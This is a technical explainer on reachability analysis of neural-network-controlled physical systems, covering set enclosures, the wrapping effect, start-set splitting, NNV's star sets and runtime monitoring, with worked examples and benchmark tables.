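# Closed-loop reachability analysis of neural network controllers and its use in runtime monitoring

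## The control loop, its reachable states and the runtime monitor

Closed-loop reachability analysis proves facts about a physical system controlled by a neural network. The analyst supplies a mathematical model of the physical system, the network's weights and a range of starting conditions. The analysis uses these to compute sets that must contain every state the model can reach within a time limit. If those sets contain no dangerous state, no run of the model that starts in the given range can reach one within that time.

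Such proofs are in demand because neural networks are increasingly used as controllers. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomous vehicles, aircraft collision avoidance, robots and building climate control among the uses. Engineers train these networks by trial and error or by having them imitate a conventional controller, and nobody can tell from the weights what a network will do in a situation that training did not cover. Developers of analysis tools compare their programs in a yearly friendly competition, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth round.

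A runtime monitor is a program that checks a single run as it unfolds and reports whether some requirement still holds. The monitor observes only the past, and reachability analysis yields bounds on the future, so the two complement each other.

### The loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. A short list of numbers, the state $x$, describes the plant at any moment, and a differential equation $x' = f(x, u)$ gives the rate at which those numbers change under a control input $u$. The loop runs like this. A sensor samples the state. The network $N$ takes the sample and computes an input. The actuators hold that input constant for one control step, a fixed interval of length $\delta$, while the plant evolves under the equation. Then the sensor samples again. In symbols, between time $i\delta$ and time $(i+1)\delta$ the plant follows

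$$x'(t) = f(x(t), u_i), \quad \text{where } u_i = N(x(i\delta)).$$

A plant and a network connected in this way form a neural network control system. Real controllers often convert the measurements before passing them to the network, for example by turning two positions into a distance, and clip the network's output. Here, $N$ includes both steps.

Our example is adaptive cruise control, a standard test problem. In Sasaki and colleagues' version, one car (the "ego" car) follows another, and the state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The ego car's acceleration $a$ responds to a command $u$ with a lag, $a' = -2a + 2u - 0.0001v^2$, where $v$ is the ego car's speed and the last term is air drag. A network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car, the difference in speed and two fixed settings, and outputs a new command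 every 0.1 seconds. Both cars are driving safely when the lead car starts to brake. The question is whether, for the next 5 seconds, the distance stays at or above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the ego car's speed.

Holding the control input constant between samples can affect whether a controller meets a requirement. One tool in the 2026 competition, immrax, models only networks that react continuously. In that model, the controller of a simple pendulum misses a requirement that the three other tools prove for the sampled version.

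### Reachable sets, and why simulation does not settle them

The starting state is known only within bounds. In the cruise control problem, the lead car starts between positions 90 and 110 at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the ego car between 10 and 11 at 30 to 30.2 m/s. Each combination of values in these ranges is a permitted starting state and produces one run. The reachable set at time $t$ is the set of states these runs occupy at $t$. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) extends the definition to a time interval by collecting the states reachable at any instant within it. Checking safety requires the interval version, because a car can come too close during a control step and recover by the next sample.

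An over-approximation of a reachable set is a computed set that contains the true one and may be larger. An envelope, also called a "reach tube" or "flowpipe", is a sequence of over-approximations, one for each time interval up to a fixed limit called the horizon. With one interval per control step, an envelope for the two cars has 50 pieces and a horizon of 5 seconds, and it gives no information about what happens after that.

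A simpler alternative is to pick some starting states and simulate. A single run in which the gap gets too small shows that the controller is unsafe, but good runs don't by themselves show that it is safe. The starting states vary in four dimensions, so a grid with 100 values in each takes 100 million runs and still leaves the states between grid points untested. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes falsification, the search for a bad run, as effective at finding bugs but unable to offer a guarantee. Finitely many runs could support a proof if one also had a bound on how far neighbouring runs can drift apart, but computing such a bound is already a kind of reachability analysis.

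Even a single simulated run only approximates the model's true motion, because a numerical solver computes it. The developers of CORA, one of the competing tools, therefore recheck a simulated violation with set-based analysis before counting it.

### Why tools enclose the set

For nonlinear systems in general, no algorithm can decide whether a given state is reachable, so the reachable set cannot always be computed exactly. The same is true of neural network control systems because, as *ReachNN* (2019) notes, they are at least as expressive as nonlinear continuous systems.

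*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that reachability is undecidable even when the plant's physics is trivial. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with two counters and three kinds of instruction: add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that takes the current line number and the two counter values and outputs their values after the next instruction. The plant adopts this output as its new state. Running the loop therefore runs the program, and the loop reaches the "stop" line exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide halting. The result holds even for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers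 and integer weights, and for a single starting state.

The theorem applies to loops that may run for any number of steps, and the problem is easier when the number of steps is fixed. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) computes exact reachable sets for a bounded number of steps when the plant is linear and discrete-time and the network's activation functions are piecewise linear. The sets split into more and more pieces as the number of steps grows. Nonlinear differential equations usually have no closed-form solution, so for plants described by them the tools compute an enclosure of the reachable set instead.

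### The algorithm and its soundness

Wang and colleagues give the generic scheme that most tools follow. Let $X_0$ be the start set. For each control step $i = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$:

1. Compute a set $U_i$ that contains the network's output for every state in $X_i$.
2. Compute a set $F_i$ that contains every state the plant can pass through during the step, starting anywhere in $X_i$ under any constant input from $U_i$.
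3. Compute a set $X_{i+1}$ that contains every state in which the plant can end the step, and use it as the next start.

The sets $F_0, \dots, F_{K-1}$ are the envelope.

Here is the first pass for the two cars, in rough numbers. Suppose the enclosure of the network's output is the interval from −3 to 2 m/s², and the lead car's braking command is −2 m/s². Because of the lag, even the extreme commands hardly change the ego car's speed within a tenth of a second, and it stays between 29.97 and 30.22 m/s. The distance starts between 79 and 100 metres and ends between 79.1 and 100.3. The required distance is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.22, or about 52.3 metres, so the requirement holds by a wide margin throughout the first step. The second pass starts from these slightly wider ranges.

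An analysis is sound if it never excludes a behaviour that the model permits. For this scheme the proof is an induction over control steps:

- At time 0 every run is in $X_0$, because $X_0$ is the start set.
- If a run is in $X_i$ at time $i\delta$, then its actual input $N(x(i\delta))$ is in $U_i$, so its motion during the step stays in $F_i$ and ends in $X_{i+1}$.
- Hence every run stays inside the envelope up to the horizon.

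The argument requires only that each of the three enclosures contain everything it is meant to enclose, however a tool computes it. Developers can therefore combine a method for networks with a separate method for differential equations and still have a proof. The argument doesn't limit the size of the sets, which in practice tend to grow as the loop repeats.

### Proven, falsified, unknown

If the envelope contains no unsafe state, neither do the true reachable sets inside it, and the tool reports the requirement as proven. If the envelope overlaps the unsafe region, the tool cannot yet conclude anything, because real runs may never reach the unsafe states in the envelope. Tran and colleagues' tool then simulates runs from 1,000 random starting states. If one of the runs breaks the requirement, the tool reports "falsified" (their term is "unsafe"), with that run as evidence. Otherwise it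 reports "unknown".

An "unknown" result does not show whether the system is safe. The system may be safe but the envelope too loose to prove it, or there may be a bad start that the random search missed. In the quadrotor problem from the 2026 competition, a drone with twelve state variables has to climb to a given altitude band and stay there. JuliaReach returned "unknown" because its envelope was too loose, while CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the requirement for the same drone, network and start set. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the start set to a hundredth of its width in each direction. Tight sets are useful in practice because they lower the chance that verification fails on a system that meets its specification, as *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out.

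### Verifying the network alone

A large related field verifies neural networks without a plant. The typical problem is to determine whether every input in one region produces an output in another. For networks built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and regions with linear boundaries, this problem is NP-complete, so it is hard but decidable. The undecidability described above arises from running the same kind of network repeatedly in a loop.

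ACAS Xu, the field's most popular test case, shows how limited such properties are. It is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype replaced its huge table of rules with 45 small networks. One much-studied property requires that the networks command a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Tran and colleagues proved it for 29 of the 45 networks with over-approximation alone. But the property covers only one evaluation of one network, not how the aircraft responds to the turn or what the system will advise a second later.

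Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop. They assumed perfect sensors, advisories that take effect at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They worked backwards from the collision states to find which earlier states lead there. To make this tractable, they rounded the state to a grid before feeding it to the networks. They refined the grid whenever the proof failed, and eventually found encounters in which the original system, without rounding, also collides. With tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft using the system, they could prove the rounded version safe.

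The cruise control problem shows even more directly why the analysis should include the plant. Tran and colleagues tested a version in which the lead car brakes harder, using the same network with two models of the cars. With a linear model, the controller was safe whenever the lead car started at 27 m/s or more. With a small friction term added, it was unsafe at every starting speed they tried. The analysis with the linear model also checked the distance only once per control step, so friction was not the only difference. Analyzing the network alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

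### The runtime monitor

The analysis described so far takes place before the system runs and covers all permitted runs, whereas a runtime monitor checks a single run during operation. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a program that reads the run step by step and gives one of three verdicts on a property. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the observed run fulfils the property, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. For example, if the ego car must never come too close, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the gap is too small. Until then it must report "undecided", because the cars might still come too close later, and on a drive with no fixed end it will never report "satisfied". *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) calls this the main disadvantage of the three-valued scheme,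 because the inconclusive verdict dominates for many interesting properties. The verdict also depends on which continuations count as possible. Bollig gives the example of a system that emits the signal p for a while, then exactly one signal, either r or e (for "error"), and after that only p forever. Once r appears, the monitor can rule out an error for good, but only because it has a model of what the system can do next. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) likewise bases its verdicts only on the continuations a model allows, and a proven envelope is one candidate for such a model.

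## Why computed bounds grow as the loop repeats

Any excess in a computed set carries over to the next control step, so it tends to build up. If the set at step 3 includes states that no run reaches, the analysis has to follow those states into step 4 too.

The bounds grow mostly because the analysis discards information about which control input belongs to which state and how the state variables depend on one another. In the cruise control problem, a well-behaved network commands braking when the gap is small and acceleration when it is large. If the analysis keeps only the range of commands, say −3 to 2 m/s², it must also include the case where the car accelerates at the smallest gap.

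### Losing the link between state and command

A system with one state variable is enough to show the problem. The plant is $x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)$, and the controller is a network with two ReLU units:

$$u = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The second term is zero for positive $x$ and the first term is zero for negative $x$, so $u = -0.5x$ in both cases and each step halves the state. If the start set is $[1, 2]$, the true reachable sets after one, two and three steps are $[0.5, 1]$, $[0.25, 0.5]$ and $[0.125, 0.25]$.

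Now suppose a tool first encloses the network's output and then adds it to the state as an independent interval. For $x$ between 1 and 2, the output lies between −1 and −0.5. The smallest possible sum is 1 − 1 = 0 and the largest is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the computed set is $[0, 1.5]$. No run reaches 0, because the system would have to be in state 1 and receive the output for state 2. The next step starts from $[0, 1.5]$, where the output lies in $[-0.75, 0]$, and gives $[-0.75, 1.5]$. In the step after that, the output lies in $[-0.75, 0.375]$ and the computed set is $[-1.5, 1.875]$.

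| Step | True set | Computed set | True width | Computed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] | 0.125 | 3.375 |
| 10 | about [0.001, 0.002] | about [−28.8, 28.8] | about 0.001 | about 58 |

The true width halves at each step while the computed width grows by half. The computation treats the set and the commands as independent intervals and adds their widths, so a set of width $w$ and commands of width $0.5w$ give $1.5w$. In the real system, the command reduces the width to $0.5w$. A stronger controller increases the mismatch. With $u = -0.9x$, the true set would shrink to a tenth of its width at each step, while the computed set would nearly double.

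Every output interval in this calculation was exact, so a better method for bounding the network's output would not have helped. The error comes from the addition, which pairs every state with every command. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* points out that, outside of pathological cases, a real controller would not apply both extremes of its output at the same state.

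### Keeping the command as a function of the state

Substituting the network's formula for $u$ before computing any range removes the error. On $[1, 2]$ the network is exactly $u = -0.5x$, so the next state is $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, and its range is $[0.5, 1]$. The same substitution works at every later step.

An interval of outputs is a range enclosure, which contains every output but doesn't show which input produced it. A functional enclosure is a simple function of the input plus an error interval. Real networks need the error interval because they are rarely linear over the whole set. For example, if the start set of the example network is $[-1, 1]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ bends at zero, and the tightest parallel straight lines that enclose it are $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$. Enclosing $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ in the same way gives a command within 0.25 of $-0.5x$. The next state is then within 0.25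 of $0.5x$, which gives $[-0.75, 0.75]$. The true set is $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and independent intervals would have given $[-1.5, 1.5]$. If the tool repeats this at every step, its sets are looser than the true sets but still shrink by a quarter each time.

### The wrapping effect

With more than one state variable, a tool can also lose the relations between the variables. The simplest set representation is a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Boxes take little computation, and *TIRA* (2019), which presents a Matlab library of box-based methods, describes them as trading accuracy for simplicity and scalability. But a box cannot represent a relation between variables, such as the velocity being low whenever the position is high.

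If a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step and starts from the square in which both variables range from −1 to 1, the true set after one step is a diamond with corners on the axes at distance $\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. The smallest box around the diamond has sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the original square's and twice its area. The next step rotates this whole box, including the four corners outside the diamond, so the tool must draw a still larger box around the result. After eight steps the state has made a full turn and the true set is the original square again, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long and 256 times the area. *Offline and Online Use of Interval and Set-Based Approaches* (2023) uses the same rotation to show that boxes grow even when the true volume stays constant.

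Computed bounds grow when the set of possible states rotates or shears and each step encloses the result in a box. This is called the wrapping effect. For example, shearing turns a square into a slanted parallelogram, which leaves empty corners in the box around it, and later steps carry those corners along. Physical systems that oscillate, such as a pendulum, rotate their state and so cause the same growth. Some papers use the term more loosely. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) applies it to the build-up of interval error around a control loop in general.

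*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a stable digital filter that computes each new value as 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a small contribution from an input signal. In simulation, the values settle near 14. In interval arithmetic, the width of the computed interval starts at 0.1, exceeds 117 after ten steps and reaches about $10^{33}$ after a hundred.

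The bounds grow because interval widths never cancel. Subtracting 0.9 times an interval adds 0.9 times its width. If the matrix $A$ describes one step of the system, each step therefore multiplies the widths by $|A|$, which is $A$ with every minus sign removed. For this filter, repeated multiplication by $A$ eventually shrinks a vector by about 5 percent per step, while repeated multiplication by $|A|$ enlarges it by a factor of about 2.2 per step. The same happens in the one-variable example, where the coefficients 1 and −0.5 add up to 0.5, but to 1.5 without the minus sign.

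One remedy is to draw boxes less often. Two turns of 45 degrees make a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself, so the box doesn't grow if a tool multiplies the two matrices first and draws a box only every second step. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend keeping the original box for any chain of linear maps, multiplying the matrices, and computing a range only at the end. This also matters inside the network because each layer multiplies its input by a matrix.

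Another remedy is to rotate the box with the set. Lohner's method, which Revol compares with several others, chooses new axes at every step by factorising a matrix. For a constant $A$, the width due to the start set then shrinks at the rate of $A$, up to a constant factor, instead of growing with $|A|$. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) uses rotated rectangles for loops with neural controllers and takes their directions from simulated runs.

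*Offline and Online Use of Interval and Set-Based Approaches* notes that this problem has no general solution, especially for nonlinear systems or when the matrix entries are themselves uncertain. Richer representations such as star sets and Taylor models keep more of the relations between variables but require more computation.

### A blow-up in practice

Even a tool that keeps the command as a function of the state can run into trouble. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, ran POLAR, the predecessor of Wang and colleagues' tool, on a system with two state variables:

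$$x_1' = x_2 - x_1^3, \qquad x_2' = a,$$

where the network computes $a$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both variables start between 0.7 and 0.9, and the controller has to steer the system into a small region near the origin while avoiding unsafe regions. POLAR encloses the network in a polynomial plus an error interval, the remainder. At the third time step the remainder for the network was $[-0.98, 0.98]$. One step later it was $[-4.47, 4.47]$. The remainders for the plant grew as well, but only from $[-0.17, 0.17]$ to $[-0.46, 0.46]$. For comparison, Tian and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs, which stayed in much smaller boxes.

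The polynomial preserves the dependency, but the remainder is still an interval. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary Taylor model arithmetic therefore suffers from wrapping too. A wider set also usually leads to a larger remainder, because the polynomial fits the network less well over it, and the larger remainder makes the next set wider again.

Tian and colleagues use this case, which covers one controller over four steps, to motivate a rival tool. It shows that the bounds can blow up, but not how often they do. Their solution is to train the network with an added layer that assigns each state to a grid cell, so that all states in a cell receive the same command. Because the command is constant within a cell, the analysis has no dependency between state and command to lose there. This works only for networks trained this way, not for existing controllers.

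### Splitting the start set

A more general way to tighten the bounds is to cut the start set into pieces, analyse each one separately and take the union of the results. This is sound because every run starts in one of the pieces. It is tighter because the states in a small piece receive similar commands, so pairing a state with another state's command widens the bounds less.

In the one-variable example with independent intervals, splitting the start set into $[1, 1.5]$ and $[1.5, 2]$ gives $[0.25, 1]$ and $[0.5, 1.25]$ after one step. Their union has width 1, compared with 1.5 without splitting and 0.5 for the true set. With $k$ equal pieces, the width after one step is $0.5 + 1/k$. Splitting also makes the network easier to enclose. For example, if the start set is $[-1, 1]$, cutting it at zero gives two pieces, and the network is exactly linear on each.

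However, splitting does not stop the growth, because with independent intervals each piece still gets 50% wider at every step. Keeping the union about 1 wide after ten steps takes 58 pieces, and every further ten steps multiply that number by 58. Splitting therefore works best when combined with a method that already tracks dependencies.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues measured both improvements in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021). Their test system is a double integrator, which has a position and a velocity, and a network commands its acceleration. The network has two hidden layers of five neurons each, and the analysis covers five one-second steps. The error is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1, so an error of 0 would be a perfect fit to the simulations.

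| Method | Command tied to state | Start set | Runtime (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | no | whole | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | no | whole | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | yes | whole | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | yes | 16 pieces | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | yes | whole | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | yes | 16 pieces | 670.26 | 12 |

CL-CROWN and Reach-LP provide the cleanest comparison because both use CROWN to bound the network. CL-CROWN reduces the result to an interval of commands, whereas Reach-LP keeps upper and lower bounds that are linear functions of the state. This difference alone cuts the error by a factor of about 400 without increasing computation time. CL-SG-IBP uses a slower technique to bound the commands but also treats them as independent of the state, and its error is still 44 times that of Reach-LP. The error values themselves look extreme partly because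 the controller drives the true set towards a point, so even a small computed set is large by comparison.

Splitting reduces Reach-LP's error by another factor of 47 but takes about 15 times as long to run. The resulting bounds are also tighter than those of unsplit Reach-SDP, which solves an optimisation problem that takes much more computation.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which loose bounds prevented a proof. The goal was to prove that the system would keep its position below 0.35 and end up in a small square around the origin. Reach-LP without splitting had an error of 848 and could not prove this. With 16 pieces, its error fell to 19.87 and the proof succeeded. Reach-SDP with 16 pieces had only a slightly smaller error, 19.35, and took 347 seconds, compared with 10 for Reach-LP.

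### What splitting costs

Cutting the range of each of $n$ state variables into $k$ pieces produces $k^n$ boxes, and each box needs its own run of the analysis. With two variables, four pieces each make 16 runs. Everett and colleagues' timings confirm that running time is proportional to the number of boxes. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, the analysis took 0.11 seconds with one box, 0.43 with four and 1.74 with 16. Halving the range of all six variables would take 64 boxes. Cutting each into four would take 4,096, or between seven and eight minutes at 0.11 seconds per box. With twelve variables, four pieces each would take about 16.8 million runs, or about three weeks at that speed. The runs are independent, so several computers can share the work, but each added variable still multiplies the number of runs by four.

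Everett and colleagues also analysed a model of a space station component with 270 state variables in about 25 seconds, without splitting. Halving the range of every variable would produce 2^270 boxes, an 82-digit number.

Tools can run fewer analyses by splitting the starting set only where it helps. One of Everett and colleagues' algorithms first simulates a sample of trajectories, then finds the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated states. It cuts that piece in half, analyses both halves and repeats until it reaches its time limit or no piece needs refinement. Variables whose starting value is known exactly need no cuts.

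Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, propose a different way to reduce computation for differential equations without a network. They split only the boundary of the start set, which has one fewer dimension, and fill in the interior afterwards. In their predator-prey example, this was much faster than covering the whole set, even at a finer resolution. But a box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ faces, so a uniform grid with $k$ divisions per side has $2n \cdot k^{n-1}$ pieces on the boundary. This is fewer than the $k^n$ pieces for the whole box only if $k$ is larger than $2n$, and it still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method also requires that different starting states never merge, which holds for the differential equations they consider. Under a sampled neural controller, two different states can have the same successor, so the method does not carry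 over directly to the control loop.

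## Sets passed through the network: NNV

NNV (Neural Network Verification) is a Matlab toolbox from Vanderbilt University. It passes a set of states through a neural network and keeps the link between each state and the command the network gives for it. When the plant is linear, NNV can use this link to compute the next set of states exactly. When the plant is nonlinear, another program computes the plant's motion, and the link is lost when NNV passes its results to that program.

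### Star sets

NNV's main tool is the star set. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, define a star by a centre $c$, a list of basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and a system of linear constraints $C\alpha \le d$ on the coefficients $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$. The star contains every point

$$x = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m$$

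whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. For example, the interval $[1, 2]$ is a star with centre 1.5, basis vector 0.5 and the constraint $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. A square around the origin has the basis vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the same limits on both coefficients. Adding the constraint $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 1$ cuts off a corner. Every bounded convex shape with flat sides is a star for some choice of vectors and constraints.

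Each layer of a network first multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, which together make an affine map. Applied to a point of the star, this gives

$$Wx + b = (Wc + b) + \alpha_1 W v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m W v_m.$$

The result is again a star. NNV computes a new centre and new basis vectors but keeps the same constraints, so the new star contains exactly the images of the old points. In the rotating-square example, where boxes grew to 256 times their original area, stars do not grow because their basis vectors rotate with the square.

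The new star uses the same coefficients $\alpha$ as the old one, so each permitted choice of $\alpha$ determines both an input and its corresponding output.

Two more operations take little computation. Cutting a star along a flat boundary $h \cdot x \le g$ adds one linear constraint on $\alpha$. Finding the smallest and largest values of a coordinate requires solving linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem with fast solvers. An earlier method in NNV stored sets as polyhedra and needed slow conversions for every affine map. The star method was on average more than 70 times faster on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks.

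### An exact ReLU layer

After the affine map, the layer applies ReLU to each coordinate. For example, a neuron's input might be $x = \alpha$ with $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. ReLU bends at zero, so no single affine map describes it on the whole interval, and the exact method splits the star there. The output is $y = \alpha$ where $\alpha \ge 0$ and $y = 0$ where $\alpha < 0$. Both maps are affine, so the result is exact, but it now consists of two stars instead of one.

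In a layer with many neurons, NNV repeats this for each coordinate in turn. If a star's range in a coordinate lies entirely on one side of zero, NNV does not split the star. Otherwise it splits the star in two, and every later layer has to process both parts. A network with $N$ neurons can therefore produce up to $2^N$ stars, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network.

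The actual number is usually much smaller. The example controller $u = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has two neurons that both cross zero on $[-1, 1]$, so it could produce four stars. But splitting the set by the sign of $x$ also fixes the sign of $-x$, so two stars are enough. For one ACAS Xu network, Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars, 60 of which reached the unsafe region of a property they had chosen for the test. Because each star still uses the coefficients of the input set, its constraints also describe the inputs that lead there. NNV assembled the complete set of unsafe inputs in about a second.

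The exact method can be too slow for larger networks and input sets. In the same study, it failed to finish within an hour on four of five networks that classify images of digits. Those four had between 250 and 4,000 neurons.

### A ReLU layer with a single star

To avoid the splitting, NNV can keep one star and accept some excess. It introduces a new coefficient for the neuron's output $y$ and three constraints that tie it to the input $x$. If $x$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, they are

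$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

On $[-1, 1]$, the last constraint becomes $y \le (x + 1)/2$. The permitted pairs $(x, y)$ fill a triangle with corners $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$.

| $x$ | True $y$ | Permitted $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap is widest at $x = 0$, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. A narrower input range gives a smaller gap, for example at most 0.05 on $[-0.1, 0.1]$.

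For a single neuron, the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line, as Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) also note in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*. They work out the corresponding cuts and relaxations for other functions made of straight pieces, such as the leaky ReLU. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid cannot be split into straight pieces, so NNV can only over-approximate them.

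For the example controller, the relaxation gives the true range of next states. With the start set $[-1, 1]$, the next state is $x - 0.5y_1 + 0.5y_2$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the relaxed outputs of the two neurons. Under all the constraints, its largest value is 0.5, at $x = 1$, and its smallest is −0.5. Parallel lines gave the wider range $[-0.75, 0.75]$. The star is still not exact, since at $x = 0$ it allows next states between −0.25 and 0.25 when the true one is 0, but these extra states don't widen the range.

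A zonotope is a star whose only constraints are $-1 \le \alpha_i \le 1$ for each coefficient. No constraint ties two coefficients together, so a tool can find the range of a coordinate by adding absolute values, without solving a linear program. However, every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot match a triangle exactly. The best zonotope for the neuron on $[-1, 1]$ is the parallelogram between the lines $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$, which has twice the triangle's area and includes negative outputs that ReLU never produces. DeepPoly, another common method, uses the same upper line as the star method but only one of the two lower bounds, which also doubles the area.

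These differences add up over six layers. The 2020 paper on NNV by Tran and colleagues compares the methods on the ACAS Xu property that requires a turn when an intruder is straight ahead:

| Method | Networks proven safe, of 45 | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact star | 42 | 1,371 |
| Approximate star | 29 | 52 |
| DeepPoly's relaxation | 19 | 72 |
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 |

The other three networks violate the property. The approximate star method therefore missed 13 networks that satisfy it, and the zonotope method missed 40.

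The approximate method's linear programs also get bigger from layer to layer, because each neuron whose input range crosses zero adds a coefficient and three constraints. NNV offers a "relaxed" star that takes less computation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a parameter that sets how far this star may exceed the approximate one; the two are the same when it is zero. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) ran all three versions on 20 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. The approximate method proved ten of them, taking 0.69 seconds per problem on average. A relaxed version took 0.30 seconds and proved one. The exact method proved only eight because it ran out of time on nine others.

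### Closing the loop with a linear plant

In a control loop, the network's output goes into the plant together with the state. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, show how shared coefficients make this step exact for a linear plant that advances in discrete steps, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$. Write the current states as $c + V\alpha$, where the columns of $V$ are the basis vectors. The exact method returns the commands as several stars $\tilde c_j + \tilde V_j \alpha$ with the same $\alpha$. The constraints of each one include those of the state set, plus the cuts that the network added. They therefore single out the states that receive these commands, and the next states are

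$$(Ac + B\tilde c_j) + (AV + B\tilde V_j)\,\alpha$$

under the same constraints. NNV adds the matrices before it computes any range, so a command that offsets part of the state cancels that part.

In the one-variable example, the start set $[1, 2]$ is $x = 1.5 + 0.5\alpha$, and the command is $u = -0.5x = -0.75 - 0.25\alpha$. Their sum is $0.75 + 0.25\alpha$, which is the true set $[0.5, 1]$. Adding the two as independent intervals gave $[0, 1.5]$.

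The exact method keeps the coefficients of the start set through every step, so it can also identify every starting state that leads to a violation. But each pass through the network can split each star again, so the number of stars grows with time. To limit this growth, NNV's faster scheme replaces all the stars at the end of each control step with the smallest box around them. NNV computes this box only after combining the state and command, which preserves the link between them within the step. The box loses the relations between the state variables, and the next step begins with new coefficients that no longer refer to the start set.

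Tran and colleagues tested both schemes on an emergency braking system. The state is the car's distance from a stationary obstacle and its speed. A network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons chooses the braking force 15 times per second, and a second network converts that force and the car's speed into an acceleration. The link is especially important with this second network, because an analysis without the link has to combine each braking force with speeds at which the controller would never apply it. From a start at 97 to 97.5 metres and 25.2 to 25.5 m/s, the bounds from an interval method and the older polyhedron method were too loose to use after only two steps. The faster star scheme had almost no error for 45 steps and very little in the last five. It took 104 seconds for the 50 steps, while the exact scheme took 831.

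They also gradually raised the starting speed until the proof failed. The highest speed that NNV could certify increased with distance, from 4 m/s at 10 to 20 metres to 26 m/s at 90 to 100 metres. The plant in all these results is a linear model that they fitted to a driving simulator. It has only two state variables, so the box loses few relations between variables.

### Where the link breaks

A nonlinear plant has no matrices $A$ and $B$ to multiply with. For such plants, NNV calls CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, which proceeds as follows:

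1. It divides the control step into many smaller time steps.
2. In each of them, it replaces the differential equation by a linear one and adds a bound on the error.
3. It returns a zonotope for each small step. The last of these sets goes back to the network and also becomes the plant's next start set.

The link between state and command is lost when NNV passes its sets to CORA. CORA receives a set of starting states and a set of permitted inputs, but no record of which input belongs to which state, so it must cover every combination to be sound. In the example, it receives $[1, 2]$ and $[-1, -0.5]$, but not the fact that both come from the same $\alpha$. CORA's algorithm also works on zonotopes, so a star with more general constraints must first be enclosed in a zonotope, which can add further excess.

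Wang and colleagues accordingly place NNV among the tools that bound the network's output and the plant's motion separately. They consider this approach good for simple cases but expect large errors when the plant is nonlinear or the start set is large. The error from separating the two depends on the length of the control step and the strength of the controller. If the command hardly changes the state within one step, pairing it with the wrong state adds little error in that step.

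### The cruise control study of 2020

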